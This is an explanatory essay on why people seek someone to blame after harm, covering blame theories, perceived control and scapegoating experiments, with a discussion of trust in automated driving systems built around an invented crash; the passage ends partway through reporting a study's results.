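# Why people want someone to blame, and how losing control affects trust in automated systems

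## What do control, blame and trust mean here?

After an accident, people commonly look for someone who was at fault. Many are also uneasy about machines whose workings they can't see or influence. A common explanation is that both reactions come from wanting to feel in control of what happens. The evidence comes from fields that developed separately. Moral psychologists study how people judge wrongdoing, other psychologists study the sense of control and its effects on stress and health, and human factors researchers study how people work with technical systems. Each field has its own vocabulary, and everyday words such as "responsible" and "trust" have several meanings.

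### One crash, three causes

An invented crash helps distinguish the meanings. Maria Keller is driving home at dusk with her car's driver-assistance system on. The system steers, maintains speed and brakes for obstacles, but Keller has to watch the road and take over when necessary. At a crossing, the car hits a pedestrian and breaks his hip.

In the first version, Keller was reading a message on her phone. The system sounded a warning four seconds before the impact, and she did not look up.

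In the second, Keller was watching the road. A software fault made the system classify the pedestrian as a shadow, so the car did not slow down. She braked as fast as anyone could have, but it was too late.

In the third case, investigators spend months examining the car, the road and the data. The recording stops two seconds before the impact, and the remaining evidence fits a slow driver, a software fault and a patch of ice equally well. The investigators close the file without identifying a cause.

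The injury is the same in all three versions, but the first has both a culprit and an explanation, and the third has neither. A reader who finds the third hardest to accept may feel that a harm is easier to live with when it has a culprit, but the missing explanation could also be the reason. Only the second version separates the two, since everyone knows what happened and no obvious person did it. An experimenter who compared only the first version with the third could not tell whether people were missing a culprit or an explanation.

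### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

A cause is anything that helped bring about the harm, and naming a cause does not accuse anyone. Keller's phone is a cause in the first version, but so are the dusk and the pedestrian's decision to cross just then.

Blame is a moral judgement that an agent is at fault for a harm. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes it from anger and from judging an act wrong. People can be angry at bad weather without blaming it, and they can call an act wrong without giving any reason beyond the rule it broke. Blame is aimed at a person or a group, and the blamer is expected to give reasons. "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" sounds odd in a way that "It's just wrong" does not. On this theory, people who don't connect an agent to the harm may feel angry, sad or worried, but they are not blaming.

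In Malle and colleagues' account, blame for unintended harm depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have. In the first version, Keller should have prevented the collision and could have. In the second, she had the duty to prevent it but not the ability. The company that wrote the software may have had both, so someone could still be blamed, but it is unclear whether that should be an engineer, a testing team, the manager who set the release date, or the firm as a whole. In the third version there is no *attributable* blame, meaning blame that people can assign to an identifiable agent.

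"Responsibility" is the word most likely to cause confusion. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists four meanings, and all four fit the crash. "Keller was responsible" might mean that she caused the collision, that watching the road was her job, that she is a competent adult who can make moral decisions, or that she deserves blame. In the second version, a speaker could defend the first three claims and reject the fourth. According to Malle, moral psychologists have almost entirely stopped using the word as a measure because it is ambiguous. People still talk about finding "the responsible person", by which they usually mean the person to blame.

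Liability is a legal duty to compensate for damage, and it can exist without blame. *Strict Liability* (Wagner, 2012) describes two basic regimes. Under fault-based liability, the injured person has to prove intention or negligence, and bears the loss if the defendant took due care. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for a source of danger pays regardless of fault. Wagner described English liability for traffic accidents as exclusively fault-based, whereas a French statute of 1985 makes the operator of a car strictly liable to pedestrians. So in the third version, on the same facts, the man with the broken hip might get nothing from Keller in England and full compensation in France.

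The European rules that apply to the software fault are changing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone at the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. This is a fairly clear case of liability without blame, though carelessness may still matter. Writing about the directive's predecessor, Wagner argued that carelessness had merely moved into the definition of a defect, because a court judging a design asks what a diligent manufacturer would have done.

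### Control, prediction and understanding

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence what happens to them, whether or not they can. Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, define it similarly and complain that researchers use the term for too many different things. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides perceived control into a belief about contingency (whether anyone's actions can change the outcome) and a belief about competence (whether the person can perform those actions). Keller might believe that a fast enough driver can always override the system but doubt that she is fast enough.

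Actual control is a fact about the world, and experimenters can calculate it in a laboratory by comparing how often an outcome follows an action with how often it occurs without the action. If a light comes on after 15 of 20 button presses, and also on 15 of 20 occasions when nobody presses, the button has no effect on the light. Psychologists call the feeling that it does an illusion of control.

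*Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (Meier, Meine and colleagues, 2025) compared how much control people believed they had with how much they actually had. Participants received unpleasant electric shocks together with bursts of noise, and the experimenters told them that pressing the correct key would end each bout. This was true for one group, but for others the keys did nothing. The length of each bout for these participants followed the average for those whose keys worked, which kept the amount of unpleasantness roughly equal. Everyone rated their control on the same seven-point scale during the experiment.

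Predictability means knowing what will happen. A bus passenger with a reliable timetable can predict when the bus will arrive but has no control over it. Predictability and control are easy to confuse in an experiment because people who control an event can usually also predict it. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* used three conditions to separate them: pain of unpredictable intensity, pain whose intensity a computer chose but participants could predict, and pain whose intensity participants chose themselves. Participants knew what was coming in both the second and third conditions, so comparing those two isolates the effect of control.

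Some psychologists treat prediction as a form of control. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* lists *predictive control* among the "secondary" strategies with which people adjust their own beliefs and desires when they cannot change their circumstances. This usage makes some sense as a description of how people feel, but it assumes by definition that a forecast can provide a kind of control, which experiments ought to test.

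Understanding means knowing why something happens, and it is separate from both control and prediction. An engineer in the back seat of Keller's car might understand exactly why the system misses pedestrians at dusk but be unable to reach the brake. Most drivers can control power steering without knowing how it works. Someone who has noticed that the car always brakes late at one junction can predict the fault without understanding it.

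### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust in a machine comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". So trust is not involved if nothing is at stake or the outcome is certain.

Reliance is the behaviour of using the machine or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because many things besides trust affect what people do. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Keller may distrust her car's braking but use it anyway because she is exhausted. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". This definition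 places trust closer to action. *Trust Us* joins the two definitions by proposing that people weigh their trusting attitude against the risk they perceive, then form an intention to rely or not.

Lee and See name three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how the machine works, which covers the user's understanding of it. Purpose is why its designers built it. Lee and See don't list the user's power to change what the machine does.

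Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead people to use a machine where they should not. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Too little trust can lead people to reject a machine that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

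Suppose that out of 100 collision alarms, 90 signal a real obstacle and 10 are false. One driver over-trusts the alarm. She thinks it never errs, so she brakes hard all 100 times without looking and makes 10 needless emergency stops. A second driver under-trusts it. He thinks it is no better than a coin toss and obeys it half the time, at random, so on average he ignores 45 real obstacles and still stops for 5 false alarms.

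A well-calibrated driver does not necessarily obey the alarm 90 times out of 100, even though she knows it is right that often. If she ignored 10 alarms at random, she could expect to miss 9 real obstacles and still make 9 needless stops. In thick fog, with only the alarm to go on, she should brake every time, as an over-trusting driver would, unless a needless stop is more than nine times as bad as a missed obstacle. On a clear day, unlike the over-trusting driver, she checks the road and doesn't brake if it is plainly empty. Obedience by itself is therefore weak evidence of trust, and a study that records only how often people follow a machine measures reliance.

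### How researchers measure these things

Most of the evidence on blame comes from vignettes, short stories like Keller's in which the experimenter changes one detail and compares readers' answers. Vignettes make it easy to vary only the cause of a crash. Their weakness is that readers are usually given the facts and judge a stranger's misfortune while in no danger themselves.

The answers are usually ratings, and the wording of the question matters. Malle found that researchers studying moral judgement variously asked how "bad" an act was, whether it was "permissible", whether it was "wrong" and how much blame the agent deserved. Massazza, Joffe and Brewin (2019) asked more carefully in *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology*. They gave 127 survivors of a series of Italian earthquakes a note explaining the difference between cause and blame, then had them rate ten candidates on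 each, from 0 to 9. Building firms averaged 4.6 for cause and 5.6 for blame, while nature averaged 7.5 and 5.5. Nature's blame rating is hard to reconcile with any theory that blame needs an agent. Blame ratings for nature also varied so much that many people must have given it close to full blame and many others close to none. Some respondents may really blame nature, while others may have used the blame scale to repeat their view of the cause, and the average does not separate the two.

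In incentivised choices, participants' pay depends on what they choose. A participant might choose between being paid according to their own forecast or an algorithm's, so a preference for deciding personally can cost them money. Simulators come closer to real behaviour. A volunteer "drives" with an automated system that fails at a set moment, and the experimenter records how long the volunteer takes to intervene. Both methods measure what people do, so researchers still have to ask about trust separately.

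Researchers often report the size of a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If one group rates its trust in a car at 4.6 out of 7, another rates it at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then *d* is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels can make an effect sound more decisive than it is, because the two groups' scores overlap considerably even when the effect is large. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, a random person from the higher-scoring group will score higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time when *d* is 0.2, 64% when it is 0.5 and 71% when it is 0.8, compared with 50% when the groups have the same average.

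### The two claims

The first claim is that people feel better when they can identify a responsible person. One proposed reason is compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel less control look for order or powerful agents elsewhere. The claim is vague. The comparison could be with a crash that has a known technical cause or with one nobody can explain, "people" could mean onlookers or the person injured, and "feel better" could mean relief for an afternoon or recovery over several years. Most importantly, evidence that people want a culprit is not evidence that they benefit from having one.

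The second claim is that people trust a machine less when they cannot see or influence its state. Seeing and influencing need separate tests, because a car could show Keller everything its sensors detect without giving her a brake, or give her a brake without showing her any of what they detect. Researchers also have to separate a loss of trust in a particular machine from algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as good. Lower trust is sometimes better calibrated, for example if the car really does miss pedestrians at dusk.

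## How do people decide whom to blame for an accident?

Some psychologists think that people first work out who caused a harm and what that person knew and intended, and only then blame. Others think that a quick hostile reaction comes first and affects how people interpret the facts. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) called these theories "blame-late" and "blame-early" in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*. If blame comes early, people will sometimes blame an accident on someone whom the evidence would clear.

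### The path model

The path model of Malle and colleagues is a blame-late theory. In this model, an observer arrives at blame by asking a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

The process starts when someone notices an event that breaks a norm. A scratch on a car door is enough, even if nobody knows yet whether a person made it. The observer then asks whether an agent caused the event, and blames no one if the answer is no. If one did, the observer asks whether the agent meant to. Blame for an intended act depends on the agent's reasons, so someone who knocks a stranger down in self-defence gets less blame than someone who does it to steal a wallet. If the event was unintended, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and was able to, which includes being able to foresee the event as well as physically stop it.

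Maria Keller's crash follows the unintentional branch. Suppose she was reading a message when her car hit the pedestrian. The injury breaks a norm, her inattention helped to cause it, and nobody thinks she meant to hit him. Everyone knows that drivers have an obligation to avoid pedestrians. Malle and colleagues argue that observers usually check obligation before capacity, because a person's role is easier to establish than what she knew and could do. Keller's capacity takes more thought, but the warning sounded four seconds before the impact. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is enough time to look up and stop, so observers blame her.

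Each change to the facts affects a particular step of the judgment. A passenger who saw the pedestrian and kept quiet had the capacity to prevent the crash but a much weaker obligation to do so. In the version with the software fault, where Keller lacked the capacity, an observer can ask the same questions about the manufacturer, such as whether it had a duty to test the car at dusk and whether an engineer had seen reports of the fault. Blame also depends heavily on which preventive measures come to mind. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues cite, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to seat belts.

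To test the order in which people ask these questions, Malle and colleagues gave participants incomplete accounts of bad events and let them ask for whatever they needed to decide who or what was to blame. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked whether someone had caused it. Once they knew that a person had, they asked whether it was intentional, and once they knew that it was, they asked about reasons. The pattern was the same when the researchers offered pieces of information instead, even when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each one.

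Another experiment tested the model's claim that people consider different information depending on whether they think the harm was intentional. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident, and rated how much he was to blame. Some then learned whether he could have prevented it, and others learned his reason for doing it. A reason implies that he meant to do it, so participants who learned his reason had to reconsider their assumption that it was an accident. As the model predicts, they took longer to revise their judgement than those who learned whether he could have prevented it.

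These experiments show the order in which people want information, but they don't show that people wait for the answers before blaming someone. The researchers had asked participants to work out who was to blame, and a person who had already decided might ask the same questions in the same order to build a case. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, gives one reason to expect more care, which is that false accusations are harmful, so communities expect people who blame someone to point to evidence. That pressure may be weak when people judge a fictional stranger on a questionnaire.

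### Culpable control

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, uses many of the same ingredients but organises them around how much control a person had. The theory has three links:

- Mind to behaviour: did the person act knowingly and on purpose?
- Behaviour to outcome: how much did the act contribute to the harm, compared with other causes?
- Mind to outcome: did the person want or foresee the harm, or should they have foreseen it?

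All three links vary in strength. When Keller reads her message, the link from mind to behaviour is strong because nobody made her pick up the phone. The link from behaviour to outcome is weaker because the dusk also contributed. She neither wanted nor foresaw the injury, but she should have known that reading at the wheel could lead to one. Alicke adds that observers consider how a person lost control. If Keller looked up too late to brake, she could do nothing at that moment, but she had chosen to look away.

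So far this is fairly close to the path model, but Alicke doubts that people assess the links neutrally. They react immediately to the harm and the people involved, even to things irrelevant to fault, such as a person's race or reputation. A negative reaction makes them want to blame someone, and they then accept weaker proof, overestimate how much control the person had, or look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. In an experiment that Alicke describes, a subway passenger who felt threatened by four teenagers shot and killed one of them. Participants could read testimony from three of four witnesses, two for the prosecution and two for the defense. Of those told that the teenagers were star athletes collecting money for their team, 75% chose to read more prosecution witnesses than defense witnesses, compared with 40% of those told that the teenagers were gang members.

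The best-known evidence for the theory is an earlier experiment about a car accident. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) had 174 students read about John, who was driving about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hit another car at an intersection. John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents in half of the stories, and to hide a vial of cocaine in the other half. Each story also included another cause: oil on the road, a branch covering the stop sign, or another driver who ran a stop sign. Students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was".

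Of the students who read about the present, 43 of 87 (49%) named John, compared with 69 of the 87 (79%) who read about the cocaine. That is a large difference for a detail that had no bearing on how the crash happened. However, John's average rating as a cause, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose only from 5.7 to 6.5 (*d* of about 0.35). The other driver's behaviour affected this rating much more. It averaged 3.9 when that driver ran the stop sign, compared with more than 7 when the other cause was oil or a branch. John's motive had no reported effect on how much compensation students wanted to give the injured driver.

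Malle and colleagues reply that the motive may be evidence of how the man drove. A man rushing to hide cocaine might drive faster and pay less attention than one rushing to hide a present, and Alicke did not measure whether students assumed so. A second experiment in *Culpable Causation* partly avoids this problem. A man named Robert misses a concert after four delays, and readers have to assume that each delayed him equally. They still singled out the delay for which he was most to blame, such as getting a speeding ticket, as the cause. But Alicke had asked them to list ways Robert could have arrived on time, and people naturally answer that question with something Robert could have done differently.

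Other results are harder to explain by a strong desire to blame. Malle and colleagues discuss a study by Nadler in which a person of bad character received more blame than a person of good character when different participants judged each, but not when the same participants judged both. Nadler took this to mean that people correct an unconscious bias once they notice it. Malle and colleagues suggest instead that the comparison helped people see that character had not caused the harm. In four of their own studies, people lowered their blame after hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it after hearing aggravating ones, whereas a simple desire to blame should have made them slower to lower it.

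On this evidence, an early dislike probably does distort blame, but mostly when the facts leave room for it. Alicke likewise expects the effect to shrink when there is clear evidence that the person lacked control. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, proposes a compromise in which judgements of cause and blame influence each other, so neither has to come first. The dispute is also partly about what "blame" means. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, define it as a hostile attitude rather than a cool judgement, although they agree with the other theories that people assess intentions and justifications in arriving at it. On their definition, anger is typically part of blaming, so finding the two together is not a sign of bias.

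### What pushes blame towards a person

Alicke also describes a tendency to favour human causes over environmental ones, even when people don't dislike the person involved. This is partly because it is easier to imagine a driver slowing down than a rainstorm stopping. Human acts are also often what made the day of the accident unusual, as when it rains every week but the driver was drunk only that day. Even slight hints of human involvement can lead people to favour a human cause. After a passenger jet crashed off Long Island in 1996, for example, there were unfounded rumours of a military conspiracy.

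People may also assign more blame when the harm is more severe. In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster published an experiment about a parked car that rolled down a hill. Participants blamed the owner more when the car injured two people than when it hit a tree stump, although he had done the same thing in both stories. The explanation at the time was that a terrible accident threatens observers' sense of control. If someone was at fault, that person could have prevented the accident, and observers can hope to avoid the same fate. Whether blaming people restores a sense of control is a separate question.

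The severity effect has been hard to replicate. Malle and colleagues cite a 2000 meta-analysis by Robbennolt that found average correlations with severity of .17 for ratings of blame and .08 for ratings of responsibility. With groups of equal size, these correspond to a *d* of about 0.35 and 0.16. At a *d* of 0.35, a randomly chosen reader of the severe story would give more blame than a randomly chosen reader of the mild one about 60% of the time.

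An effect that is small on average can be strong in particular stories, and even a weak effect can matter in court. Under negligence law, jurors must judge a defendant's conduct without regard to how badly the other person was hurt. In *The Effects of Injury Severity on Jury Negligence Decisions*, Greene, Johns and Bowman (1999) tested whether jurors do this by having 417 adults, in juries of five to eight, judge a simulated car accident. They varied whether the driver had been careless and whether the injuries were severe. Carelessness strongly affected the jurors' judgements of liability, and severity had a smaller effect despite the legal rule.

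Outside a courtroom, considering severity is less clearly a mistake. Malle and colleagues point out that worse outcomes often follow from worse carelessness, so a reader who knows little else may reasonably infer that a driver who killed someone was paying less attention than a driver who bruised someone. They also question whether bad outcomes increase blame or good outcomes reduce it. In a story that Alicke and others used, a homeowner shoots a man in his daughter's bedroom, and the man turns out to be either a dangerous burglar or the daughter's boyfriend. Some of these studies added a group that never learned who the man was. Compared with that group, readers who learned he was the boyfriend did not blame the homeowner significantly more, but readers who learned he was a burglar blamed the homeowner less. Readers seem to have been reducing blame for a lucky outcome more than looking for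 someone to punish.

*Defensive attribution* is the idea that people assign blame in ways that protect themselves. Kelly Shaver developed it in 1970 in response to Walster's work. Observers who can imagine having the same accident have reason to fear both the accident and being blamed for it. A reader who often checks his own phone at the wheel might therefore blame Keller less than a reader who doesn't drive would. Jerry Burger's 1981 meta-analysis found a weak overall tendency to hold people more responsible for severe accidents, but the tendency reversed among observers who resembled the person who caused the accident. Defensive attribution can therefore give observers a reason to blame something or someone other than the person nearest the accident.

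Hindsight makes an accident look more foreseeable than it was. Once people know that Keller's software mistook a pedestrian for a shadow, the fault seems like something any competent engineer would have tested for. Alicke describes an experiment in which participants judged a psychiatrist's decision about whether to release a patient. Those who learned that the decision had turned out badly blamed the psychiatrist more and thought the facts in the patient's file had favoured the other choice. Alicke interprets this as people bending evidence to justify blame, but ordinary hindsight would produce much the same answers. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average hindsight effect of *d* = 0.39. This measures how much knowing the outcome shifts people's estimates and recollections, so the effect on blame could be smaller.

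The last of these biases can lead people to blame the victim. The psychologist Melvin Lerner's just-world theory holds that people need to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens that belief, and one way to protect it is to decide that the victim was not entirely innocent. In the original experiment, participants watched what they believed was live footage of a woman receiving electric shocks. Those who expected her suffering to continue rated her character less favourably than those who thought it was over.

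*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) collected 55 experiments on whether observers think worse of a victim when the injustice is greater. All eight that used apparently live footage found that they do, with effects between 0.5 and 1.7 on a scale almost identical to *d*, though most of these studies were small. Of the 32 that used written stories, 15 found an effect in that direction and 17 found the opposite. The more vivid studies were also mostly older, so changing attitudes could explain some of the difference. Dawtry and colleagues then ran two new experiments and found that more vivid presentations made people judge victims more harshly. This is a problem for blame research, because much of it relies on short written stories.

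People who don't openly blame a victim may still assume facts that imply she was at fault. In *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame*, Hafer, Rubel and Drolet (2019) showed 254 people a video of a distressed young woman who had lost her hands and legs after a blood infection. Some expected a second video to show her recovering, and others had no such reassurance. Open blame was low in both groups and did not differ between them. But those without the reassurance thought it more likely that she had caught the infection through something she could have avoided, such as unprotected sex or an unlicensed tattoo. They rated this likelihood 3.4 on average on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 in the other group (*d* of about 0.4). They were no more likely to suspect a scraped knee or a nail.

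The path model can explain some victim blaming. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people blamed a rape victim more when they focused on what she could have done differently, which amounts to a judgement about capacity. But the model applies to people who have broken a norm, which a victim hasn't done. Niemi and Young (2014) suggest in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* that such cases may be exceptions to the standard models.

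### Dyadic completion

All of these theories begin with a harm and at least one person who might be blamed. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues ask what happens when someone suffers but there is no obvious wrongdoer. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz argue that people understand wrongdoing through a template with two roles: an agent who intends and acts, and a victim who feels the result. The agent needs a mind that can plan and choose, and the victim needs one that can suffer. When people can see only one of the two, they tend to infer the other, which Gray and his colleagues call *dyadic completion*.

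If seeing a victim suffer makes people look for someone responsible, they might settle on something nonhuman when they can't find a person. Gray and Daniel Wegner tested this in 2010 with a story about a family having a picnic in a valley when the water rises. The flood either drowns the family or only ruins their lunch, and the story either includes a dam worker who caused the flood or mentions no human cause. Participants held God most responsible when the family drowned and the story mentioned no human cause. Gray and Wegner argue that God is easy to hold responsible because people think of God as able to act and plan but hardly able to suffer. They also reported that belief in God was more common in American states where people suffered more, for instance from disease and violent crime. This comparison is weak evidence for a psychological mechanism because states differ in so many other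 ways.

The picnic experiment is better evidence, but it may not be about blame. Religious participants might attribute the event to God because they think God causes or permits everything that no human does, without believing that God was at fault. Much of the later research on dyadic completion tests the opposite inference, whether people who condemn an apparently harmless act go on to imagine a victim. Evidence that they do does not show that people also imagine a culprit when someone is hurt and nobody is obviously to blame.

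Critics have mostly attacked the larger claim that all of morality fits the template. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others argue that people condemn disloyalty, disrespect and impurity even when nobody suffers. Graham and Ravi Iyer also objected that the theory's terms were too vague to show what would count against it. The objection about victimless wrongs matters less for accidents, which have a victim by definition. Malle and colleagues' account raises a more relevant difficulty. In their view, a bad event almost always makes people ask why it happened, including whether an agent caused it, but people can conclude that none did. Dyadic completion depends on the stronger claim that people tend to find an agent whether or not the evidence supports one.

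### When there is no agent with a mind

In the path model, an agent can deserve blame only if it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Ice, babies and dogs cannot do this. Observers who find no such agent should not blame anyone, but they can first look further back for someone who had the duty and the ability to prevent the harm. When a dog bites a child in a park, people look for the owner. In the same way, they can look past a car to its manufacturer. Separate experiments have studied how people divide blame when a machine is involved.

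Alicke's theory of culpable control predicts that people will be less willing to leave the search unfinished. Dislike should affect blame most when the evidence about control is weak, so people should tend to blame whoever nearby makes the worst impression. In the version of Keller's crash where the investigators never find a cause, the theory predicts that people will blame her more if she was on her way home to hide cocaine than if she was hiding a present, although the investigators' file is the same. The path model allows for this only if the cocaine makes people think that she was driving less carefully. An experimenter could test the two explanations against each other by adding a recording that shows exactly how she drove.

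According to dyadic completion, the more the pedestrian suffers, the harder people should look for an agent, and if no human fits, the more inclined they should be to see intention in something else, such as God, fate or the car. The Italian earthquake survivors who gave nature an average of 5.5 out of 9 for blame may have been doing this. Or they may have used the blame scale to express anger, which would not contradict the path model. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to ask survivors whether they thought the earthquake had happened for a purpose.

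## Does having a culprit restore a sense of control?

According to compensatory control theory, people want to believe that events are orderly rather than random. Some of that belief comes from feeling that they can influence events themselves. When that feeling weakens, they rely more on an outside source of order, such as God or the government.

In 2008 the psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues tested the theory by asking people to describe a recent pleasant event that they had either controlled completely or not controlled at all. Those who recalled an uncontrolled event then expressed more belief in a God who controls what happens. They did not express more belief when the questions presented God only as a creator, which suggests that they were looking for control and not just comfort. The researchers chose pleasant events so that a bad mood could not explain the result.

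Similar effects seem to occur in the other direction. *Chaotic suffering, blame, and moral outrage* (Keefer, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants became more confident in their own control after watching a video suggesting that society sometimes fails to achieve justice. In other experiments, people who lost some faith in one outside power, such as God, gained faith in another, such as government.

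By 2015, when Landau, Kay and Whitson reviewed the research, the theory covered much more than religion. Researchers had reported that people with less control found horoscopes more convincing and preferred theories that divide Alzheimer's disease into fixed stages. This breadth makes the theory harder to test. If people can make up for lost control in a dozen ways, and an experiment finds no change in one of them, the participants may simply have used another.

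### Why a culprit might help

A culprit is less obviously reassuring than a benevolent God. Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012), in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, argue that a culprit helps because people can identify, understand and act against a person or group, and they can't do this with chance. After Maria Keller's crash, someone who blames her can demand that she lose her licence, and someone who blames the manufacturer can avoid its cars. If the investigators never find a cause, people can't do anything comparable. The idea goes back to the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who argued in 1969 that people cope with a chaotic world by concentrating their fear on things they can control.

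The psychologist Peter Glick argued that a scapegoat has to seem both able and willing to cause the harm it is blamed for. The Nazis, for example, pointed to the success of Jews in banking and the media as evidence that Jews could have ruined Germany. Older theories held instead that people prefer scapegoats who are too weak to fight back.

A powerful and malicious enemy ought to make people feel less in control, which is a problem for Glick's view. Rothschild and colleagues reply that people can direct their efforts against even a powerful enemy, but not against an unexplained disaster. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, doubt the similar argument about conspiracy theories. They point out that people have more pleasant and respectable ways to restore a sense of order, so it is unclear why anyone would choose to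 believe in a hidden group that means them harm.

The argument that having a culprit restores a sense of control also combines two separate benefits, having an explanation and having someone to punish or avoid. If the explanation provides the relief, a known software fault would provide it equally well, and blame is unnecessary.

The theory at least differs from dyadic completion, in which seeing a victim suffer is enough to make people infer a wrongdoer. If people blame to regain control, they should blame more when they feel less in control and stop when they have regained it in some other way.

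### The enemy experiments

Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010) reported four studies of how people think about their enemies in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*. In the first, they reminded people of dangers that could strike anywhere, such as natural disasters and airborne diseases. People who generally felt little control over their lives then attributed more influence to a personal enemy, holding that enemy more responsible for possible misfortunes unrelated to these dangers, such as lost computer files or suspicious activity in a bank account.

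In the second study, the researchers threatened some participants' sense of control. These participants believed more strongly that their political enemies were conspiring to manipulate an election, for instance by tampering with voting machines. In the third study, people were especially likely to see an enemy's influence in their lives when society seemed disordered. This fits the theory, because people who trust their society to keep order have less need of an enemy.

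The first three studies concern what people believe when they feel less control, and only the fourth tested whether the belief helps. After a threat to their control, participants who read about an enemy of uncertain power saw less risk in the world and felt more in control of their lives.

Keefer describes a later experiment with Rothschild and Hauri that makes it less clear that blame plays any part in restoring a sense of control. The researchers reminded people either of cancer that strikes at random or of lung cancer caused by smoking. Among people who were afraid of spiders, the reminder of random cancer lowered perceived control and raised estimates of other risks, such as heart attacks. Neither effect occurred if they then saw pictures of spiders instead of plants. Keefer's explanation is that they could attach their fear to something they knew how to avoid. Presumably nobody blamed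 spiders for cancer, so if this result is right, a definite threat can restore a sense of control without a culprit.

### Blaming oil companies

Rothschild and colleagues studied blame more directly. People in the earlier experiments blamed enemies for unrelated misfortunes, whereas a scapegoat gets too much of the blame for one particular harm. The researchers proposed two separate reasons for scapegoating. People who can't explain a harm may blame someone to feel more in control, and people who feel partly responsible may blame someone else to feel less guilty.

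In the first study, 114 people on an American university campus completed a survey in exchange for candy. They were split into three groups. One group read that "unknown sources" were destroying the environment, then rated how much control they had over tornadoes, droughts and similar hazards. Another read that people's everyday choices were destroying it, then rated how well statements about driving short distances or using a clothes dryer applied to them. The third group answered questions about their personalities and read nothing about the environment.

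Participants then marked their answers to several statements on a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 13. The researchers measured perceived control with one statement: "There is nothing I can do to prevent worsening environmental conditions." They reversed the scores so that higher numbers meant more control. The group that read about unknown sources averaged 7.9, and the personality group averaged 10.2. Guilt averaged 7.0 among those who had considered their own habits and 5.3 in the personality group.

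Finally, everyone rated how much oil companies were to blame for environmental destruction and deserved punishment for it, on a scale from 1 to 6. The personality group averaged 3.94, compared with 4.66 among participants who had read about unknown sources (*d* of about 0.7) and 4.53 among those who had considered their own habits (*d* of about 0.6). The higher average in the unknown-sources group is odd if people were only reasoning from what they had read, because learning that nobody knows the cause gives them, if anything, less reason to blame oil companies.

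Statistical analysis supported the two proposed routes, in which unknown causes raise blame by lowering people's sense of control and personal habits raise it through guilt. But measured feelings of control and guilt together accounted for only about a fifth of the effect of unknown causes. The single, crude question about control might have missed much of what people felt, but something else may also have increased their blame. Reading about environmental damage could itself have made people angrier at oil companies than the personality group, which had not been thinking about it.

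In the second study, which dealt with this problem, all 61 students read an article about the dangers of climate change, and only the section on its causes differed. Students read that the cause was young Americans, who were their own age group, that it was middle-aged Americans, or that scientists could not identify it. Each student then wrote about either something they controlled completely or something that made them a good person. In what looked like a separate study, they rated how much international corporations deserved blame and punishment for climate change.

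Students who had read that the cause was unknown rated corporations an average of 4.37 out of 6 if they wrote about being a good person, but 2.92 if they wrote about something they controlled. The pattern reversed among students who had read that young Americans were responsible, with averages of 4.15 after writing about control and 2.90 after writing about being good. When the article blamed middle-aged Americans, the type of writing made no significant difference, with averages of 3.38 and 3.52.

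This is the best evidence that the two motives are distinct. Each writing task lowered blame only when the article posed the threat that the task addressed. If either task had worked by improving people's mood, it should have lowered blame whatever the article said about the cause. But each of the six groups had only about ten students, so a few unusual people could have changed a group's average considerably. Every student also completed one of the two writing tasks, so the study doesn't show how much they would have blamed corporations without one.

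### Did the culprit help?

In the third study, Rothschild and colleagues asked what a culprit does for people. Half of the 64 students read that young Americans were causing climate change, and half read that the cause was unknown. They then answered questions about either oil companies or the Amish, a religious community known for avoiding much modern technology. As the researchers expected, students thought that oil companies contributed far more to climate change (4.8 out of 6, compared with 1.9). The students then rated their control over their own lives, their guilt about global warming and their willingness to help reduce it. The averages, all on scales from 1 to 6, were:

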